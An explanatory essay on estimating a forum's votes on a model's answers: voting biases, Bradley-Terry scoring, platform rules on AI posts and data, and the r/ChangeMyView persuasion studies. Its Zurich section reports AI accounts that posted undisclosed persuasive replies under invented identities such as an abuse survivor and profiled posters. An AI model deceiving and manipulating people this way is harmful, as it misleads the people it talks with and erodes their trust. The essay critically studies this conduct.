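# Estimating how an online community would rate a model's answers without posting them

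## What a community vote measures

Many online forums let members vote on one another's posts to show approval or disapproval. On Reddit, a site with thousands of topic communities called subreddits, a member can give each comment one upvote or one downvote, and the comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. These votes interest people who evaluate language models because much of what users ask a model for (advice, opinion, fiction) has no answer key, and some communities have been voting on replies to such requests for well over a decade.

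Suppose a model has answered 500 questions from an advice forum, and an evaluator wants to know how the forum's members would vote on the answers. The most direct test is to post the answers and count the votes, but many communities forbid undisclosed or machine-written posts. The evaluator then has to estimate the votes without posting, and must first decide exactly what to estimate.

### The quantity to estimate

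A raw score is a poor target because its meaning depends on the size of the audience. Forty points is a high score in a small subreddit but unremarkable in a thread with thousands of readers. Comparing the model's answer with a human answer to the same question removes most of that problem. The target is therefore the probability that a member of a named community prefers the model's answer to a typical human answer to the same question. The win rate is this probability averaged over the 500 questions, with ties counted as half. If one member judged each question once, chance alone would move a win rate near 50% by about four percentage points in either direction.

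The definition leaves three things open, and each can change the number without a word of the model's text changing.

What a vote rewards depends partly on the community. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) took 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. They gave the language model GPT-4o each comment and the comment it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords explaining the upvotes. Grouping the keywords gave 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Only humour and relatability appeared in at least three quarters of the subreddits in both years, while conciseness did so only in 2016. Most of the rest appeared in fewer than a quarter. Even humour was missing from r/legaladvice in 2022. That subreddit's rules also discourage personal anecdotes, and GPT-4o's keywords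 gave no sign that its voters rewarded personal experience, which voters elsewhere often did.

The keyword lists call for some caution. Two annotators judged that 77% of the extracted values were present in the comments, which is decent, but GPT-4o extracted them only from popular comments. Humour may be just as common in comments nobody upvoted. Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem in a second analysis, which compares high-scoring and low-scoring comments on a combined measure of supportiveness, agreement and politeness. Among subreddits where the relationship was statistically significant, nicer comments were *less* likely to score high in 76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022. In r/aww and r/science, however, nicer comments were much more likely to score high in 2016. A uniformly warm model could plausibly gain votes in one forum and lose them in another.

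*PrefPalette* (2025), which models Reddit preferences with readable weights, points to similar differences. Supportiveness carried extra weight in support communities such as r/raisedbynarcissists, while hedonism and tradition did in r/femalefashionadvice. *ComPO* (2024) ties every preference in its dataset to a subreddit, because the same answers to the same prompt may be rated differently in different communities. A community's preferences can also change over time. For r/2007scape, a forum for an online game, the values that Goyal and colleagues extracted included "agreement" in 2016, but by 2022 it had disappeared and "critical perspective" had appeared.

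The evaluator must also say what a "typical" human answer is, because a model's win rate is hard to interpret without that baseline. It could be a random comment, the median one, or the one the community liked best. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, used two baselines for 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a self-discipline forum: the top-scoring comment in each thread and the comment at the 90th percentile. Their 161 raters, recruited from advice-giving jobs such as teaching and human resources, rated the top comment above the 90th-percentile one on every dimension of advice quality. They rated GPT-4o and GPT-5 above both. The models' lead was therefore larger against the 90th-percentile comment, and would presumably be larger still against a random one.

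A vote may also reflect what voters know about the author. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) tested this with 100 pieces of relationship advice, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Raters were told that a person or an AI had written each piece, regardless of who had. In the first experiment, with 641 raters, the label had no significant effect on rated quality. But nearly a third of the original participants had failed to recall their instructions, so the second experiment repeated the label on every page. Its 500 raters gave advice labelled human 3.91 out of 5 and advice labelled AI 3.60. GPT-4's advice still scored higher than the human advice, at 4.05 against 3.46 averaged over both labels, so the model's advantage was roughly twice the penalty for the AI label. Earlier readers had found the texts especially human-sounding,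 which may have reduced the penalty.

Other evidence points to a stronger penalty for AI labels. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust. It also cites work suggesting that the penalty arises where readers believe some of the content is machine-made and some is not, which fairly describes a public forum today. Disclosure can also change how readers judge human writers. Some readers quoted in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) thought better of an author after learning that no AI was involved.

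In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector over long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024 and compared the scores of comments flagged as machine-written with those of human comments from the same subreddit and month. They found no reliable difference in 76 of 102 subreddit-months. The machine-written comments scored higher in 25, ten of them in r/relationship_advice, and lower in one (r/worldnews, June 2023). This is the nearest thing to real community votes on undisclosed machine text, but the comparison did not match comments by topic or by how well known their authors were, and the flagged comments were longer than the human ones. People had also chosen to post the flagged comments, perhaps after discarding worse drafts.

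So the evaluator has to choose whether to label the answers as a bot's, and state that choice. Unlabelled answers test how the text reads, while labelled ones test how the community would receive an openly declared bot. The two win rates could easily fall on opposite sides of 50%.

### What goes into a score besides liking

Even a real vote count would measure this probability only roughly, because forum members seldom compare two answers directly. They scroll, see only some of the comments, and vote on a few.

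When a comment is posted has a large effect on its votes. Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, studied 3.16 million comments on 96,123 posts in mental-health subreddits and found that the earlier a comment arrived, the larger its share of the thread's upvotes. This is partly because an early comment is available to more voters. To measure that part of the effect, they simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and voted at random among the comments already there. Early comments also got more votes in the simulation, but their advantage was smaller than in the real data. The researchers think the difference is probably because early comments sit higher on the page, collect more votes, and stay there. Reddit also breaks ties in favour of the older comment.

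Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate every comment on seven aspects of quality, and the average rating barely tracked a comment's rank by upvotes (an absolute correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be perfect). Part of the mismatch may be a difference in taste between GPT-4 and the members, since the seven aspects included empathy and encouragement but not humour. The low correlation therefore doesn't prove that votes are mostly noise.

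Position also has a measurable effect on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for technology news. Articles that entered the ranking on the first page finished with a median score of 35, against 5 for those that entered on the second, according to *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015). With controls for the time and day of submission, starting on the first page was associated with 57 more upvotes on average.

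The effect of earlier votes is harder to isolate, because a comment with a high score may attract more upvotes simply because it is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor isolated it in *Social Influence Bias* (*Science*, 2013), using a randomized experiment on a news-aggregation site that they could not name. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or no vote. According to a news story carried by Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 comments got the upvote and 1,942 the downvote, which leaves about 95,000 as controls. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups had to come from that first vote.

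The first person to view a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than a viewer of a control comment, and comments with fake upvotes ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in his summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that they drew some further downvotes, but that upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting an injustice cancelled these out. He and his co-authors also checked whether the fake upvotes had merely attracted more generous voters. They found little sign of this and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion. MIT News reports that this herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news.

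The 25% figure does not apply directly to Reddit. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran the same kind of experiment there, adding one random vote to each of tens of thousands of posts and comments. An early upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but did not significantly raise those of comments. An early downvote lowered the final scores of comments by 37%. The results probably differ from those of the 2013 experiment because Reddit orders comments by score, whereas the site in that experiment ordered them by time. A downvoted comment on Reddit therefore drops out of view before other readers can upvote it. A single hostile early reader could take away a large part of a posted answer's score, so posting each answer once would be a noisy test even if the rules allowed it.

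Voters are a self-selected minority. In *Consumers and Curators* (2017), a study of browsing on Reddit, about half of the users voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions with the site. A score therefore reflects only the preferences of members who vote, which may differ from those of members as a whole.

Reddit scores still carry some information about preference. Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018), in *GuessTheKarma*, showed pairs of images from eight subreddits to 2,660 players of an online game, who chose the one they preferred before seeing either score. Each pair got about 50 judgments. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. When one image came from the top 5% of its subreddit and the other from the bottom half, the figure was almost 90%. The study tested images rather than advice, and the players were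 not necessarily members of the subreddits. Still, the result suggests that the gap between two comments' scores is good evidence of which one people prefer when it is wide, but very weak evidence when it is narrow.

### Putting preferences on a scale

Most of the methods for estimating votes work with pairwise comparisons, records that say only which of two answers somebody preferred. The standard way to turn these records into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer a quality score (not to be confused with a forum score) and assumes that the difference between two quality scores fixes the probability of a preference:

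P(A preferred to B) = σ(a − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here a and b are the quality scores of answers A and B. The function σ, called the logistic or sigmoid function, converts any difference between scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on that difference, so adding ten to every quality score doesn't change it.

To fit the model, a computer adjusts the quality scores to make the recorded choices as unsurprising as possible. The penalty, or loss, for each comparison is

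loss = −log σ(winner's score − loser's score)

with the natural logarithm. Suppose the model's answer has a quality score of 1.2 and the human answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted preference for the model's answer is σ(1), or 73%. If a member does choose the model's answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the member chooses the human answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31.

| Difference in quality scores | Predicted preference for the higher-scored answer | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
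|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

An upset adds more to the loss than an expected result does, and it also changes the fitted scores more. When the two quality scores differ by 1, the loss gradient has size 0.27 for each expected win, which widens the difference, and 0.73 for each upset, which narrows it. If members choose the model's answer 73% of the time, these effects cancel and the difference stays at 1. With enough votes on a pair, the fitted probability for each answer settles at the share of voters who chose it.

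Published rankings often multiply scores by a constant, which makes the gaps between models larger numbers. *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of data-science agents from 2,038 human votes, reports a gap of 133 points between its top two models and converts it to odds of about 2.15 to 1. At those odds, voters would prefer the top model 68% of the time, which is a difference of 0.77 on the scale used here.

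The win rate over the 500 questions is the average of the 500 probabilities. Averaging the quality differences first and then converting the result to a probability gives the wrong answer. If the model's answer leads by 3 on half the questions and trails by 1 on the other half, the average lead is 1, which converts to 73%, but the win rate is 61%. A preference of 50% can describe a community that finds two answers equally good or one split evenly into two camps that each strongly dislike the other's favourite, and both cases get a quality difference of zero.

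### Five kinds of proxy

A proxy is a measurement used in place of the community's votes. An evaluator who cannot post the model's answers can choose from five kinds.

- **Archived votes:** the evaluator trains a vote predictor on votes that one or more communities have already cast, then applies it to the model's answers.
- **Recruited raters:** people who know that they are judging, paid or unpaid, read the answers and rate or compare them.
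- **Public voting sites:** visitors to a website compare answers from different models and vote for the one they prefer.
- **Reward models:** a model trained on human comparisons gives any answer a number for how much people would like it.
- **LLM judges:** a general language model, given suitable instructions, scores the answers or picks the better of two.

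## What online communities allow evaluators to post and collect

How much an evaluator needs a proxy depends on what the target community permits. Forums may have different rules for posting a model's answers, influencing the votes on them, and collecting votes that members have already cast. Reddit, for example, has no sitewide ban on machine-written text but has almost closed off access to its data, while Hacker News bans generated comments but lets anyone download its archive.

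### Posting answers on Reddit

Reddit's sitewide rules mostly concern who runs an account rather than who wrote its posts. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts using permitted automation would carry an App label and that Reddit would ask suspicious accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. According to PPC Land (2026), he declined to set a sitewide rule on AI-written text, leaving that to individual communities. He called writing with AI "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

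A person who pastes a model's answer into Reddit by hand therefore breaks no sitewide rule on AI text, though the subreddit may have its own. A program that posts the same answer needs the label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), software built on Reddit's own platform is labelled "Developer Platform App" and other automated accounts are labelled "App". Since 31 March, Reddit has put the label on an app's profile instead of its posts, so voters who never open the profile may miss it. An evaluator who wants to know how the community would receive an openly declared bot should probably also state in each answer that a bot posted it.

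Running an unlabelled bot is risky even for an evaluator willing to break the rules. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, often before any user sees them. If an account looks automated, Reddit may ask its owner for a passkey or a face scan on the owner's own device, and may restrict the account if the check fails. Huffman said such checks would be rare, but an account that posts 500 long answers in a few weeks is the kind likely to trigger one, and the evaluator could lose it halfway through. Social Media Today reported that Reddit had already promised more checks in 2025, after a backlash against University of Zurich researchers who ran undisclosed AI accounts on the site.

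Reddit also clarified in 2026 how its Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of the site, applies to AI agents. It counts them as apps, and an operator may run one labelled account but may not create accounts in bulk. This limit prevents evaluators from posting through many accounts and averaging the results, which would be the obvious way to reduce the noise that early votes add to a single posting.

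Subreddits also have their own rules, which volunteer moderators write and enforce. *AI Rules?* (2024) collected the published rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits to measure how common rules about AI were. They were rare overall, but 17% of the largest 1% of subreddits had them, and the number of subreddits with such rules had more than doubled in a year. They were more common in communities about art or celebrities and less common in those offering social support. Many were about AI images, so they don't apply to someone posting advice.

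The 17% figure is two years old and probably too low. It counts any rule about AI, whether a ban or a disclosure requirement. The absence of an AI rule doesn't mean a subreddit has agreed to host an experiment, since moderators can still remove a machine-written answer as spam or low effort. Consent arguably matters most in the support forums, where AI rules were least common, because people post there in distress and expect a person to reply.

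Enforcement is becoming more automatic. In August 2026 Reddit expanded Rules Hub, which uses language models to check whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a community's rule. Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities and was making it available to all new ones, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Moderators choose whether suspected violations are sent to a review queue, filtered or removed. It is unclear whether the models can reliably recognise machine-written text. Many communities also filter posts from accounts that are too new or have too little karma (a running total based on the votes a user has received). Social Media Today reports that Reddit wants communities to rely less on these thresholds, but they remain in use.

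An evaluator who does post should therefore record removals separately from low scores. A removed answer may have a score of 1 only because no member saw it.

### Hacker News, Stack Overflow and LessWrong

The Hacker News guidelines read: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026) dates the rule to 11 March 2026. Hacker News has no equivalent of Reddit's App label, so a bot-written comment is unacceptable even if it is disclosed as one.

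The ban is much older than the written rule. The site's moderator, who posts as dang, had earlier explained that Hacker News never allowed generated comments or bots, except for the account that posts the monthly hiring threads. He was reluctant to add this to the guidelines because it arguably followed from the existing ones, the area was changing quickly, and members were handling the problem fairly well themselves. In December 2025 a member asked for a rule against replies of the form "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said", in a thread titled *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*. The guideline that followed in March goes further than the practice dang described, since it also covers comments that a person wrote and an AI edited.

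Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned generated answers in December 2022. The ban still stood when the site's parent network, Stack Exchange, began a trial of AI answers, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. The trial ran only on sites whose moderators had agreed to it. Its software drafted answers but hid them until members had checked and edited them. Moderators could also limit the trial to certain questions, such as old unanswered ones. This is a decent way to introduce machine answers with consent, but it would be a poor test of a model because the text people vote on is partly the work of the members who edited it.

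Rules on AI-generated content vary across the network's other sites. Since February 2024, the default rule has required users to credit AI tools for any content the tools generate. At that time, 25 sites replaced the default with a notice that such content is not allowed, according to *Proposed changes to Help Center articles*. They included Academia, Mathematics, Writing, Personal Finance & Money and Pets. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one site's rule applies to another, even when the same company runs both.

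A ban may also change what people write, and so change the human baseline. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with Reddit before and after the ban, assuming that both sites would otherwise have changed in similar ways, and found that Stack Overflow's users wrote their answers differently afterward. Answers from 2021, early December 2022 and 2024 are therefore not interchangeable as a baseline, and ChatGPT presumably wrote some of the "human" answers from the weeks around the ban.

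LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a main subject, allows more. An archived version of its policy treats posts by autonomous AI agents, in nearly all cases, like posts by people who write with AI help. Both must meet the site's usual quality standards, so in practice somebody has to check and edit the text. The policy makes an exception for quoted AI output if the author labels it and gives details such as the model and the prompt, the output is itself the subject of analysis, and the author adds something substantive. An evaluator could therefore publish an article about a model's answers and quote them in full. However, readers would be voting on the article, and a good analysis of bad answers might get many upvotes.

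### Should it matter who wrote a comment?

Communities that restrict AI text usually cite quality or authenticity, the two justifications that *AI Rules?* found most often. Stack Overflow's moderators first cited quality, complaining in 2022 that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked right, and that people could post them far faster than volunteers could check them. Models have since become much better at programming, so the complaint about errors is much weaker now, but the complaint about volume still holds because a generated answer takes seconds to post and minutes to read.

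On Hacker News, the objection to generated text is about authenticity, so better models would not resolve it. The member who asked for a rule in December 2025 said they came for the human conversation and that long generated texts got in the way.

The strongest argument against such bans is that readers should judge a comment by its content. In a comment headed *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a Hacker News user argues that dismissing an insightful comment because an AI helped to write it is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an argument by its source. The user adds that people already get help from search engines, spell-checkers and friends who proofread, so it is arbitrary to draw the line at "AI-edited" comments.

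The second step is fairly convincing against the ban on edited comments, because it is hard to say why a grammar tool should be acceptable and a language model that makes the same corrections should not. It is less convincing against the ban on generated comments, because the model then supplies the opinion, which a spell-checker doesn't do.

Many comments, such as proofs and bug fixes, are equally good whoever wrote them. But in advice forums, a comment's value often depends on who wrote it. "I left a job like that and regretted it for years" is useful because it happened to somebody, and when a model writes the same sentence, it is false. Even when a generated comment makes no such claim, a reader who replies to it may be hoping to talk with a person.

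An evaluator can also run a private test in which raters judge answers without knowing who wrote them. This meets the objection and keeps to the community's rule.

### Influencing votes

The rules on vote manipulation are clearer. Rule 2 of Reddit's content policy bars content manipulation, according to the company's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q4 2023)* to California's attorney general. Reddit's Responsible Builder Policy, which has governed developers' and researchers' access to the site since November 2025, also forbids manipulating votes or karma. Hacker News asks its members not to solicit upvotes.

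Evaluators clearly may not vote from a second account or ask colleagues to upvote the model's answers. The most informative kind of experiment on voting is probably forbidden too. Repeating Glenski and Weninger's random voting on Reddit today would be vote manipulation, however good the reason, and would require Reddit's agreement first.

A bot can distort the measurement without breaking a community's rules. It can answer within seconds of a question appearing and gain the advantage that early comments have, so the model's rating partly reflects its speed. An evaluator with permission to post should therefore delay each answer, for example by the time that a randomly chosen human comment took to arrive in a similar thread.

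### Collecting votes already cast

For years, anyone could download Reddit comments and their scores through its API, which lets outside software read the site. In November 2025, Reddit ended self-service access and began to require approval under its Responsible Builder Policy. In August 2026, it promised to keep supporting limited public access for the time being. Eight weeks later, it announced that public access would end in March 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*).

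| Date | Change under Reddit's September 2026 schedule |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access |
| 13 November 2026 | Reddit switches off RSS feeds, which let software follow a community without logging in |
| 12 January 2027 | Reddit starts to remove access for apps and users that have not registered or answered its messages |
| March 2027 | Public access ends for everyone else |

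Only partners with written agreements are exempt. Reddit says it is ending the feeds because scrapers use them on a large scale. The same concern has affected ordinary web pages. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in late October Reddit began requiring visitors to log in to see anything beyond the homepage. The restrictions also affect small projects. In *Reddit Closed Its API*, Lane (2026) describes seeking a key that same week just for read-only searches of a handful of developer subreddits.

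The Responsible Builder Policy also forbids training AI models on Reddit data without written approval. This includes models that only predict which of two answers a subreddit would prefer, so an evaluator who already has the votes still needs the same kind of permission as a company training a chatbot. Showing an LLM judge a few threads as examples isn't training in the usual sense, but the evaluator still has to obtain the threads legitimately.

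Approved users must also respect deletions. Reddit's 2024 content policy already barred companies that license its data from using deleted posts, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. An evaluator therefore has to keep each comment's identifier, check regularly whether the comment still exists, and drop it if it doesn't. The dataset shrinks over time, so nobody can repeat an old result exactly. Someone who loses API access in March will also find it hard to learn which comments have been deleted. Researchers have already released several datasets built from Reddit votes, which save evaluators from collecting their own, but older copies very likely contain comments that users have since deleted.

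Hacker News has a public API that needs no key, but the API gives scores only for stories and polls. The site shows a comment's score only to its author, so outsiders can't learn from the archive which replies members liked. Stack Exchange has published copies of its posts for years, including the score of every answer. For an evaluator interested in programming questions, these copies are far easier to obtain than Reddit data.

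### The routes that remain

Evaluators can still estimate a community's votes in four ways without breaking its rules. The methods differ a good deal in price and in what they measure.

Posting from a labelled account with the moderators' consent is the only route that yields real votes on the model's own answers. On Reddit, a newcomer would now have to build the bot on the Developer Platform, since the public API no longer takes new requests for access. Getting consent is probably more work than building the bot, because the evaluator has to write to moderators and explain the test, and many will refuse or not reply. Moderators who agree are probably friendlier to AI than most, and their members may be too. Posting is also slow. At 20 answers a day, which may already be too many for a small forum, 500 answers take 25 days. The result applies only to answers that voters know, or could know,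 came from a bot, so it can't show how the same text would do without the label.

**Licensed or approved data.** Reddit's agreement with Google was worth $60 million, according to BNN Bloomberg. An evaluator who needs one subreddit's history would presumably pay a tiny fraction of that, but there is no price list. Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reported Huffman saying that commercial users should pay under "bespoke" arrangements resembling mergers and acquisitions, which suggests that a deal would take lawyers and months of negotiation. Reddit promised academics their own programme after it restricted the API, but the programme had not materialised by October 2025, according to a conference talk summarised in Snurb's *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (2025). Even a licence provides only votes on what people wrote, so the evaluator would still need a vote predictor for the model's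 answers, which would introduce its own errors.

In a closed test, the evaluator copies questions from the forum, collects the model's answers privately, and shows them to raters beside human answers. Nothing appears on the forum, so its rules on AI posts don't apply. This is usually the cheapest method that involves people. If a comparison takes three minutes and a rater earns $20 an hour, 500 comparisons cost about $500. However, the raters are not forum members, and they know they are judging. The data rules also still cover the copied questions and human answers. Advice questions describe real people, and searching for the exact wording may identify them. Asking the posters for permission solves this but takes time. Paraphrasing is quicker but may remove an unusual detail that the best human answer addressed.

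With the moderators' approval, the evaluator can recruit **a consenting panel of members** from the target community to compare answers on a separate site. Twenty-five members who each judge 20 pairs would cover all 500 questions in about an hour apiece. Members can agree in advance to judge some machine-written answers without being told which they are, so the evaluator can measure the win rate with and without labels and not deceive anyone. Paying them at the same rate would again cost about $500, but recruitment takes longer, and a small forum may not have 25 willing members. Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical members. Since many members of a forum hardly ever vote, the evaluator should ask panel members how often they vote and check whether the regular voters prefer different answers from the rest.

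## r/ChangeMyView measured live and offline

On r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". Two groups have used the forum to measure how persuasive language models are. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted model-written replies there for four months and counted the deltas. OpenAI had people privately rate replies to old posts from the forum. Both found that models did better than people, but their main figures measure such different things that neither can confirm the other.

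### The Zurich experiment

The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* explains the researchers' reasons and methods. Many earlier studies of persuasion had paid crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks, to read arguments in a controlled setting. The researchers thought this inadequate because such settings leave out much of what affects people's opinions in ordinary life. Crowdworkers also know they are being observed, which may change their answers. A poster on r/ChangeMyView has picked the topic, usually holds the view, and awards a delta without thinking about an experiment.

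From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran new posts through the same steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to web search, screened out posts that needed knowledge of anything after 2023.
2. A program randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability.
3. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies.
4. An LLM judge ran a single-elimination tournament among the 16, so the winner had to beat four other drafts in a row.
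5. A semi-automated account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes after the post appeared and never less than ten.

A researcher also reviewed every comment for harmful content.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the drafts for the Generic and Personalization conditions. In the Generic condition, they saw only the post. In the Personalization condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the Community Aligned condition, all the drafts came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on comments that had won deltas.

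| Replies | Share earning a delta | 95% interval | Rank among regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99th percentile |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98th percentile |
| Community Aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88th percentile |
| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | |

The human baseline covers every comment that replied directly to a post, and counts a comment as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the thread beneath it. This favors the humans, but the baseline also includes hasty one-line replies and replies that arrived after the poster had lost interest. The researchers report that their results held up when they controlled for how quickly each comment arrived.

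The last column compares the models with individual people who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the previous year. A delta rate of 0.18 would put a person above 99% of them, and above 98% of the "experts", regular users who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

Personalization made almost no difference. With about 159 posts per condition, which fits the published intervals, the gap between 0.18 and 0.17 is about two deltas. An evaluator copying the design could leave out the profiling and probably lose very little. The profiling was also among the most intrusive parts of the design.

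The deletions are more worrying. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded the 583 that were later deleted, which left 478. If posters who were unwilling to reconsider deleted their posts more often, deltas would be unusually easy to earn on the remaining posts. The models earned roughly 70 deltas on those 478 posts. Even if they earned none on the other 583, their overall rate would be 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. The human rate would presumably also fall if it included deleted posts. So the models' lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

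Some of the comments may also have been hidden from members. According to Administrata, a site that reposted a news article on the experiment, Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts. A shadowban hides an account's comments from other users without notifying its owner. A hidden comment can't win a delta, so if the 478 comments include hidden ones, the true rates for visible comments were higher.

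The experiment's accounts also received more than 10,000 comment karma from ordinary votes on more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. That is roughly six points per comment, but the abstract gives no matching figure for human comments in the same threads, so six points could be good or bad.

### How it came out

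As planned, the researchers disclosed the study to the forum's moderators. The moderators told the members over a weekend in late April 2025 (Ho, 2025). The researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments and apologised.

Much of the anger was about the identities the bots claimed. One wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another "as a Black man" criticising Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. These inventions also affect the measurement, because a poster may have awarded a delta on the strength of an experience that never happened. The researchers did not report how comments with invented identities performed compared with the rest. An evaluator whose model refuses to pose as a person should therefore expect a different, probably lower, delta rate.

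According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers defended the study by arguing that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views, that a person had checked each comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Above all, they thought the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

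The moderators answered that researchers had already studied the risk of manipulation by language models extensively, and that nobody needed to experiment on people without their consent. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they also rejected the idea that novelty excuses a study. They said they had helped more than a dozen research teams before, but objected that this team had not asked first and had manipulated members instead of observing them.

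The researchers' best argument is about feasibility, but it covers only part of what they did. Telling a poster that a reply came from a bot would clearly have changed the result. Asking the moderators in advance would have changed it only if they refused, and the likelihood of a refusal is hardly a reason not to ask. The manual review doesn't help the defence much either, since the comments with false identities passed it.

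Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", suspended the accounts, and prepared formal legal demands against the researchers. Its chief legal officer said the company had not known about the experiment until afterwards, according to 404 Media. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that forum members who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part in good faith.

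The university's ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the principal investigator but declined to block publication, saying that it lacked the power, that the insights were important and that the risks were minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the only public results are those in the abstract, which they wrote while the experiment was still running. Outsiders can't check which posts disappeared or reanalyse the comments.

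### OpenAI's closed test

OpenAI (2024) described its own ChangeMyView test in the system card for o1, the safety report that accompanied the model, and OpenAI (2025) repeated the test for o3-mini. The company collected existing posts from the forum, with "persuasive human responses" as the baseline, and prompted its models to reply to the same posts. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or a model reply and used a rubric to grade the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these evaluations.

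OpenAI reported the results as percentiles, meaning the probability that a random model reply gets a higher rating than a random human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI concluded that they argued very well but were not clearly superhuman, because it would have wanted a score well above the 95th percentile to say that. An older model, GPT-3.5, had reached only the 38th percentile, so the test was useful for distinguishing weak models from strong ones but much less useful for comparing strong models.

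The moderators of r/ChangeMyView compared this test favourably with the Zurich experiment because OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum and did not experiment on unwitting members. OpenAI also had an agreement with Reddit to train on its content.

OpenAI soon stopped reporting the test. The system card for deep research, a research agent released in February 2025, still included it, with models again between the 80th and 90th percentiles. The card for GPT-4.5, from the same month, listed only two persuasion tests, in which a model tries to talk GPT-4o into donating money or saying a codeword. Neither test has a human judge, so neither can be used to estimate how a forum would respond.

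The test therefore disappeared before April 2025, when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tracks, and removed persuasion from the list. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to severe harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and persuasion did not fit. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political use, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

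There is little sign that the test will return. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

OpenAI had said in both February cards that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real campaigns also depend on personalization, distribution at scale and repeated exposure. This is a reasonable objection to using the ChangeMyView test to measure danger, but it matters much less to an evaluator who wants to know how people would receive a single reply.

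### Why the headline figures don't compare

The Zurich models earned deltas at up to six times the human rate and ranked as high as the 99th percentile, while OpenAI's reached the 80th to 90th. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that models do better in a live forum than in a private test. The Zurich percentile compares a model's delta rate with those of individual users. OpenAI's compares single replies, so it is essentially a win rate.

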